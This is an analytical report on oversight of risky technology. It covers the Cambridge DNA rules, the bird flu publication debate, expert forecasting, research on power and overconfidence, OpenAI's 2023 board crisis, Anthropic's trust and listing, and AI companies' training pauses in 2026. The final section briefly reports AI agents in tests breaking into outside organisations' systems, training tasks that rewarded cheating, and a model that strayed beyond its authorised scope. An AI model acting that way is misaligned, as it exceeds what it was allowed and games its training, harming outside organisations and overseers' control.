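
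The Cambridge rules have nevertheless lasted. According to Cambridge Day, they were the first of their kind in an American community, many other towns copied them, and the city's committee was still at work when researchers began using the gene-editing tool CRISPR. One reason the rules have lasted is that the later version of the law, in City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), adopts the NIH guidelines and any future amendments, so the council does not have to vote again whenever the science changes. That partly answers the complaint that legislatures are too slow to regulate fast-moving technology.

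### The bird flu papers

By 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Two teams with NIH funding had altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. They wanted to learn how a natural virus might start a pandemic, but their papers might also show someone how to make a pandemic virus.

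The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the two journals should publish. The board could only advise. Its members debated for more than five weeks, in hundreds of emails and over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials.

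Four months later they reversed themselves. After meeting on 29 and 30 March 2012, they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some corrections. The government accepted the advice on 20 April, Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*.

The US advisory board reversed its stance partly for scientific reasons. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* (Yong, 2012) explains that Fouchier had rewritten his paper to make clear that his airborne virus did not kill the ferrets it infected, a point some members had misunderstood. The board also heard confidential evidence about the benefits of the research. Paul Keim, its acting chair, said that a new government policy on screening dangerous research had influenced him too, because he was mainly worried about what the next experiment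 would be.

But the 12 and the six disagreed about basic facts even after reading the same paper. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out their reasons.

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Was the altered virus both airborne and highly dangerous? | Apparently not | Apparently as dangerous as the original strain |
| Could someone misuse the details in the near term? | No | Yes |
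| Would the details help health officials? | They might improve monitoring of wild viruses | Probably not soon, and they might distract attention from natural mutations |

The board also had fewer options than in November. Officials said that export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it impractical to share the details only with approved people, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who had preferred limited sharing in November, but thought full publication better than none, would now vote to publish without having changed their mind about the danger. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they still preferred limited sharing. The reversal is therefore poor evidence that the board had corrected a mistake. Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb was similar, in that the officials preparing the choice never developed a middle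 option.

### Advisers with something to lose

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused the organisers of arranging the March meeting to produce the result they got. In a leaked letter, he complained that the experts who assessed how easily others could repeat the work were doing the same kind of research. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) quotes his view that the board needed "disinterested subject matter experts". CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directs, but it also reported the other side in detail.

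Amy Patterson of the NIH denied the charge. She said that the members were themselves experts chosen for their impartiality, and that Osterholm had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had not commented on it (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested scientists whom the NIH did not invite (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*), but Patterson said she had received no names from him.

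The NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, was asked whether members might have feared for their grants if they voted against publication. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he told Scientific American, but he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge "preposterous".

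In November the same board had unanimously opposed full publication of NIH-funded work, so money alone does not explain the votes. Osterholm's complaint about the choice of speakers is harder to dismiss, because honest members can reach a biased conclusion if most of the people who brief them want the same answer. Nobody is known to have used the papers to cause harm, but that is weak evidence of who was right, since even the minority did not claim that an attack was likely in any given year.

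The board also became involved much too late. In 2006 an NIH panel recommended research on how bird flu might start to spread between people, and one of its members recalled that the possibility of deliberate misuse "didn't really surface". In 2007 the NSABB proposed screening projects for such dangers at the outset, but scientists resisted the extra work and the government did little about it. By 2011 the viruses already existed, and the only decision left was what to publish about them.

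### How accurate are expert forecasts?

Famous cases can mislead because people remember them for their drama. For a more systematic study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and followed the results for about two decades. Their forecasts were little better than chance, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were usually more accurate. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it.

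Tetlock found that people who combine many ideas and readily admit doubt, whom he called foxes, made more accurate forecasts than people who explain everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs. In a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers also found that accuracy improved when people had a short training in probability, worked in teams, or joined other forecasters with the best records.

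Such tournaments often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a forecast of 90% scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A committee that only votes cannot be scored this way. One member of the flu board could have seen a 1% chance of misuse and another a 0.001% chance, and both could have voted to publish. Nobody could tell from their votes and later events which of them had judged better.

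The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has applied these methods to AI. In 2022 it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035, but AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, and in 2026 it reported that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

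The biologists at Asilomar overestimated a hazard, while the AI experts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. Governments therefore can't correct expert advice by always assuming that the truth is worse, or better, than the experts think. The AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the Olympiad, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped there, though it had helped little in Tetlock's earlier work on politics.

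Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. In the same 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had months to persuade each other, but their estimates hardly changed. Forecasters with a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not do as well at predicting a disaster that has never happened.

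There is even less evidence on committees across many technologies. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner offered some partial evidence in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted on a false alarm, and judged that only four were. Many of the others involved real dangers or questions that were still open. But because they looked only at alleged false alarms, their study can't show how often expert committees are right overall, and the agency that published it favours precaution. The tournaments are decent evidence for training, teamwork and keeping score. They don't show whether removing members with a financial stake or adding lay members makes a committee more accurate, and one board in Cambridge and one dispute over bird flu are too few cases to settle either question.

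## Experiments on how power affects judgment of risk

A leader who underestimates a danger may have been overconfident before gaining power or may have become so afterward. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of power by randomly giving some people a little of it and observing how they judge risks.

Most of these experiments draw on a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argued that powerful people have more rewards and freedom, so they notice what they could gain and act on it with little hesitation. People with little power face threats and punishment, so they look out for danger, reason more carefully and hold back. If that is right, the people with the authority to take a risk are the least likely to notice it.

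### Optimism, overconfidence and advice

In *Power, optimism, and risk taking*, Anderson and Galinsky (2006) reported five studies of students. In three of the studies, they put some students in a powerful frame of mind. Researchers usually do this by asking one group to write about a time they had power over someone, and another to write about a time someone had power over them.

According to Newswise, the students who felt powerful gave lower estimates of dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease. They more often chose a riskier plan for a car manufacturer that had to close plants. They also saw less danger in sex without a condom and were more willing to have it. Anderson and Galinsky concluded that power led people to take more risks because they saw less danger. The effect was weaker when the powerful person felt responsible.

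In the other two studies, the researchers only measured how powerful students felt. Those who felt more powerful were more optimistic about avoiding turbulence on a plane, which no passenger can control, and revealed more of their interests in a negotiation. Personality could explain both results, since confident people may both feel powerful and take risks.

In *Power and overconfident decision making* (2012), Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues tested how power affects people's bets on their own knowledge. In one experiment, described in *Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), participants wrote about having or lacking power, answered six factual questions and bet money on how well they had done. Those who had written about having power lost money, and the others did not. In another experiment, the researchers assigned people powerful or powerless roles, then gave them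 a leadership test and false scores. People in powerful roles again lost more money, except those whose scores made them doubt their competence.

Fast and colleagues let people choose whether to roll a die themselves or have someone else roll it. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008) reported that everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it themselves, compared with 58% of the low-power group, although who rolls does not affect the odds.

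*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies of whether powerful people take advice. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how far they took advice. In the second, participants rated their own power before a task in which they received advice. In the last two, the researchers manipulated participants' power. People with more power used advice less in all four studies, apparently because they were more confident. In the fourth, they also made less accurate final judgments.

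The survey of professionals comes closest to a real workplace. But its participants were not assigned their jobs at random, so the results may reflect companies promoting people who were already confident and ignored advice.

### Power that can be lost

Leaders can lose their positions, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how that possibility affects their risk-taking. Jon Maner and colleagues found in 2007 that people with a strong desire for power made more cautious choices once they had it if their position was unstable, because they did not want to risk losing it.

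In 2011 Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments, people with an insecure hold on power took more risks than people whose power was secure, which the researchers attributed to stress. Both findings can be true, because Maner's applied to people who particularly wanted power. But together they give no clear prediction for a chief executive who fears that a competitor is about to overtake the company.

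### Real power and real money

Later experiments have not supported the best-known idea in this field, that "power poses" make people take more risks. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from an experiment with 42 people, that holding an expansive posture for two minutes made people take more risks, raised their testosterone and lowered their cortisol, a stress hormone. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 200 people in 2015, and other teams ran preregistered tests, publishing their plans before collecting data. People who held the poses said they felt more powerful, but the poses did not reliably change their behaviour or hormones. Carney has since said that she no longer believes the effect is real.

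Writing about power may have a similar weakness. In *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (2021), Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues suspected that some participants guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. They compared the writing task with one that gave people actual power. In each group of seven, one person divided five lottery tickets among five others, while the seventh only watched. The instructions did not mention power.

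The 1,633 online participants then rated their own willingness to take risks and did two tasks for money. In one task they inflated a digital balloon, earning a point with each pump but losing the points for that round if it burst. In the other they chose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of winning $7. The lowest sure payment they preferred to the gamble showed how much risk they would take.

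| Measure of risk-taking | Average increase with power | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating from 1 to 7 | 0.17 points | 0.10 |
| Pumps per balloon | 0.27 pumps | 0.02 |
| Sure payment preferred to the gamble | $0.01 | 0.01 |

The self-rating was the only measure that differed significantly between people with and without power, and it barely did (p = 0.04). The margins of error on the two paid tasks make an increase in risk-taking of more than about 0.12 standard deviations unlikely. Published experiments on power typically report effects of nearly half a standard deviation, although they cover many kinds of behaviour besides risk-taking.

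Of the participants who wrote an essay and then rated how powerful they felt, 46% identified the hypothesis afterwards, compared with 7% of those who did the ticket task and gave no rating. The effect of power on risk-taking did not differ significantly between the methods, so Khademi and colleagues showed that guessing the hypothesis is a plausible problem, but not that it produced the earlier results.

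Their experiment also gave people very little real power. Each ticket in the pre-test had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so all five together were worth 50 cents on average. People who handed out the tickets said they felt quite powerful, but they controlled far less than the head of a large company does.

In contrast, *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) reports a real-money experiment with 388 people. Participants put in a state of power invested more and made riskier gambles than either a neutral group or people who lacked power. They were also more optimistic but did not perceive the risks as smaller, which conflicts with Anderson and Galinsky's explanation. If powerful people see the same danger as everyone else but expect things to turn out well, giving them better risk estimates may not help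 much.

Khademi's experiment was about four times as large, so it is stronger evidence about whether a brief experience of power changes how people make risky choices. An effect may exist under conditions that nobody has identified yet, but it is probably much smaller than the early studies suggested.

By early 2015, researchers had published at least 293 experiments on power, but only 17% included powerful people, powerless people and a neutral group. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell whether power makes people bold or powerlessness makes them timid. Comparisons of powerful people with a neutral group found an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations in experiments without a powerless group and 0.37 in experiments with one. Selective publication may have exaggerated the effect.

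Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted in 2011 to inventing data, co-authored the reports of about a dozen of the 293 experiments. His admission does not show that their data were false, and he did not co-write the papers by Anderson and Galinsky, Fast and colleagues, or See and colleagues.

Even when an experiment finds a difference, power may not be the cause. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* repeated a study in which thinking about power had improved people's motor skills, and found little or no effect. Some large changes in people's sense of power came with almost no change in performance, and one of the largest improvements in performance came with almost no change in sense of power. Any improvement may instead have come from people finding it slightly more engaging to write about having power than about an ordinary day.

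Researchers have also confused influence over other people with personal power, or control over one's own life, according to *A two-factor scale of perceived power*. A founder who holds most of a company's votes has a lot of both, while a chief executive whom the board can dismiss has less personal power. An experiment that doesn't separate the two kinds of power cannot predict whether the founder and the chief executive would behave differently.

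### Overconfident chief executives

Economists can't randomly assign people to run companies, but they can observe executives making expensive choices. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept holding stock options that had risen a lot in value. A prudent executive normally cashes in such options and invests the money elsewhere, because an executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company.

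*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) found that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If an ordinary executive had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15.5% chance. Investors also reacted worse to overconfident executives' deals. The buyer's share price fell by about 0.9% when they announced one, compared with about 0.1% for other executives.

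An executive might also keep options because of good inside information. Malmendier and Tate considered this, but found that executives who kept their options did not generally earn more than they would have by investing in the stock market as a whole. The measure is still indirect, because it relies on inferring a belief from a financial decision.

Overconfidence also has advantages for a company. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives obtained more patents and patent citations for the same research spending, mainly in innovative industries. Shareholders may therefore reasonably want an overconfident executive to run an AI company. They can sell their shares if a project fails, but people outside the company cannot escape an accident that affects everyone.

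### Does power change people, or do confident people get power?

Malmendier and Tate's study of acquisitions does not show that running a company made anyone overconfident, because confident people may be more likely to get the job. A survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri (2013) found that chief executives were more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population, which fits either explanation.

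Selection can produce this pattern even when boldness brings no advantage on average. Suppose five cautious managers each earn $5 million for their company, while five bold managers each have an equal chance of earning $10 million or nothing. Both kinds earn $5 million on average. But if the company promotes whoever earned the most, a bold manager gets the job unless all five gambles fail, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor formalized this argument in a 2008 model in which overconfident managers are more likely to become chief executives because they underestimate risks and so take more of them.

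People also differ in how much they want power. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong desire for dominance were more willing to take risks and more likely to see them as beneficial. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, consider whether power changes people or gives them more freedom to act as they already wanted to. In the second case, a cautious person might stay cautious in office, while a reckless one would face fewer obstacles.

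A few field studies come closer to separating the two causes. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives who had won prestigious business awards with similar executives who had not. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than those of the other executives, and the winners spent more time on activities such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. The effects were strongest where shareholders had weak control. This suggests that a rise in status can change how someone behaves, although the matched executives may have differed in ways Malmendier and Tate could not observe. The study also did not measure how the executives judged danger.

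Daniel Enemark and colleagues (2016) studied Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an election. Because chance largely decides a very close race, the winners and losers should have been similar beforehand. In games, those who had held office were more likely to return a favour. Holding office therefore changed their behaviour in a way that can support either cooperation or corruption, but the study did not measure risk-taking.

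### Hubris syndrome

In the journal *Brain* in 2009, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders develop a personality disorder from holding power, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, a belief that history or God will vindicate the leader, and so much concern with moral rightness that the leader disregards cost and practicality. A diagnosis required at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome.

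They reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous 100 years and saw the syndrome in several of them, including David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain and Margaret Thatcher. They required the symptoms to appear after the person gained power, so their account at least addresses the problem of selection.

The evidence for hubris syndrome is weak, though. Owen and Davidson relied largely on biographies and public behaviour, and they knew how each leader's career had turned out. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher. They had no comparison group of people who spent the same years without power. Several of the symptoms overlap with narcissistic personality disorder, and hubris syndrome is not a diagnosis in psychiatry's standard manuals. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for psychiatrists to diagnose public figures they have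 not examined, and a list of symptoms is even less reliable when used by someone without medical training. People can criticise a leader's decisions without deciding whether the leader is ill.

### What this means for AI companies and governments

The laboratory experiments are weak evidence about how any particular head of an AI company or government judges risk. Students and online workers experienced power for a few minutes, while these leaders hold it for years, with large staffs and often large fortunes. Their feeling of power might grow into lasting overconfidence, or long experience of failure might make them more careful, and the experiments can't show which.

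Selection probably matters at least as much as the effects of power. Someone who thinks that building advanced AI is far too dangerous is unlikely to found a company to build it. Even if power changed nobody's judgment, founders would tend to have lower estimates of the risk, or more faith in their own ability to manage it, than equally informed people elsewhere. Dario Amodei has said there was some randomness in who came to lead the industry, but only people willing to do the work could have ended up leading it. Heads of government are selected differently, by voters and parties who may reward visible confidence.

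Which remedies would help depends on whether leaders become overconfident in office or are overconfident when selected. Term limits would reduce overconfidence that develops in office, but if selection is the main problem, they could replace one confident person with another. A more varied set of candidates would help with selection but would not prevent power from changing whoever won. Outside review addresses both causes, but only if the leader has to act on it. If See and colleagues are right that powerful people discount advice, reviewers who can only advise will have the least influence on the leaders who most need them.

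## The removal of OpenAI's chief executive and the limits of company boards

A leader can ignore reviewers who only give advice, but a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Five days later he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### The board's powers and the vote

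OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both, and OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Investors could not elect or remove directors, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

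Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Sutskever voted with the outsiders to remove Altman, which gave them a majority of four, the smallest possible. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the vote might well have failed if the board had replaced them.

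The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). They gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions three more departures, including the research director's.

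### How the decision came undone

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Some had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Murati also tried to bring Altman back, so on 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

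On 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone, and that the directors had told senior staff that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

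The directors may have been right about their legal duty, but destroying the company would not have stopped the work. The same people could have continued it at Microsoft, which had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and no nonprofit would have supervised them there.

Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat. OpenAI's employees had used their ability to refuse to work, which is normally a check on leaders, to protect Altman.

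### What came out later

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the previous directors had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, so they were not entirely disinterested. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

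On a podcast that May, Toner said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures. If she is right, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety matters less than it seems, because directors can't oversee safety if the chief executive misinforms them about it.

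In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had not shown it to Altman, because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussion disappear. Most of his evidence was screenshots from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He thought the directors had rushed because they lacked experience.

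Murati's role as a source helps to explain the board's silence. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Optimist* (2025) that the directors did not want to identify her, even while she and other executives demanded an explanation from them.

### Why the board lost

The directors who lost their seats may have worried about Altman's "full-speed-ahead" approach, as *Who Controls AI?* (Corn, 2023) says, but WilmerHale found that this was not why they dismissed him. The episode was therefore a less direct contest between profit and safety than the columnist Kevin Roose suggests in a verdict Corn quotes, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." Leviathan here means the fear that AI could kill everyone. Many people shared Roose's view that commercial interests had prevailed over caution.

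The other explanation is that the directors lost because they were unprepared. They had no lasting replacement for Altman and no agreement with Microsoft, and they gave the staff only one vague sentence of explanation. Secrecy was reasonable before the vote if they expected Altman to outmanoeuvre them, but that reason no longer applied afterwards, when they could have described some incidents without naming their sources. Toner has said that employees came to believe the only options were Altman's return or the company's collapse, and a better-prepared board might have offered them another.

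But Murati and Sutskever signed the letter even though they had supplied the evidence themselves, so it is doubtful that an explanation alone would have kept the staff. Altman also kept his job after the later disclosures, though by then the board had taken office as part of his return. Employees stood to lose a great deal of money if OpenAI collapsed, and nobody can tell how many signed out of loyalty and how many signed to protect their shares.

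In a comparable case at Uber, the founder, Travis Kalanick, resigned as chief executive in 2017 after five large investors demanded it. More than 1,000 employees asked for him back, without success. They were a small minority of Uber's staff, whereas over 90% of OpenAI's employees signed their letter. OpenAI's investors, unlike Uber's, also wanted the chief executive back. OpenAI's board probably lost so quickly because it was poorly prepared, but once Microsoft had offered every employee a job, even a well-prepared board would have had little bargaining power.

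### OpenAI's new structure

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. To go ahead, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

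- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra precautions or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but only observes at the company's.
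- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of important changes to its governance.

The attorneys general had more success than the 2023 board because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure, and investors had made some of their funding conditional on the restructuring. Employees could not get round a state official by moving to Microsoft, and the officials had many months to negotiate. But their leverage was greatest before they consented. To enforce the terms now, they have to notice a breach and be willing to go to court over it.

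The safety committee can block releases, but the conditions do not explicitly let it stop a training run, such as the one OpenAI paused in 2026. The committee also depends on the company for its information, as the board did when Toner served on it. At first, every foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The conditions required only two directors, including Kolter, to serve on the foundation's board alone, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. A foundation run by nearly the same people is a weak check on the company's directors. It also has a financial reason to keep the company growing, because most of its wealth is in the company's shares.

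Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI's move towards profit was lawful. He accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving OpenAI $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). After a three-week trial in May 2026, nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late. The judge accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case, WNYC reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Much of the testimony had been about Altman's honesty. The court did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises or misused donations, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported (2026).

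### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither executives nor investors formally appoint them. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the user loops pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors.

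The trust's majority has also depended on a single seat. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the trust filled four of the seven board seats, ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected one director. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and according to loops the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so on most matters the trust's directors could not outvote the others. He presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him.

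Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company's charter contains no such procedure, so loops infers that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that after the listing the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with the support of his staff. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders have a formal way to do the same to the trust. There is a case for allowing an override, since trustees who choose one another could go badly wrong and nobody else could replace them. But it would be safer to give that power to people the trust does not supervise.

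Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The main legal change gave the founders a special share that keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company sells. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Together, the founders and the trust can elect every director, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

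The arrangement can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, the company takes back their special share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its seats. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so outside investors would gain influence slowly.

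These rules protect Anthropic from shareholders' votes, but OpenAI's investors had no votes in 2023 either. The investors had influence because OpenAI needed their money and its employees wanted to sell shares. The cash from the listing makes Anthropic less dependent on any single investor. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a trust that wanted to slow the company down would have to take those bills into account. Employees who can sell their shares at any time may feel freer to oppose the founders, or may dislike anything that lowers the share price.

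Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said this leaves it wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to consider the public benefit, so most of the people that duty is meant to protect cannot. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The trust matters most if he or a successor breaks that promise, and it has not yet had to act in such a case.

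### Google, Meta and xAI

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's shares to those of companies whose founders hold extra votes. At Google's parent, Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half the votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote them when the two agree. Neither is chief executive, so Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, still answers to someone else.

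Zuckerberg runs Meta and has about 60% of its votes. Musk controls most of the votes in SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. Either company's board could in principle dismiss its chief executive, but he could then use his votes to replace the directors who did it. OpenAI's directors did not face that threat in 2023 because Altman had no such votes, yet he still got his job back.

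## Decisions to train, pause and release at AI companies in 2026

Boards can rarely overrule the people who run AI companies, so a great deal depends on what those people decide. Most of their big decisions in 2026 followed incidents that came to light in July, when AI agents in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' computer systems, more seriously in OpenAI's case.

| When | Decision | Main reason |
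|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Competitors might pull ahead |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks for about a month | Too many tasks rewarded cheating |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | The July incident and signs that its next model might be dangerous |
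| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training tasks for several weeks | Its own incidents |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | Its tests suggested that the safeguards were good enough |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
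| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Security and alignment |

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's own published rules on which AI capabilities call for which precautions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models, but a new version dropped that promise in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

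Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It says many of these goals need work from people across the company. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not stop a training run.

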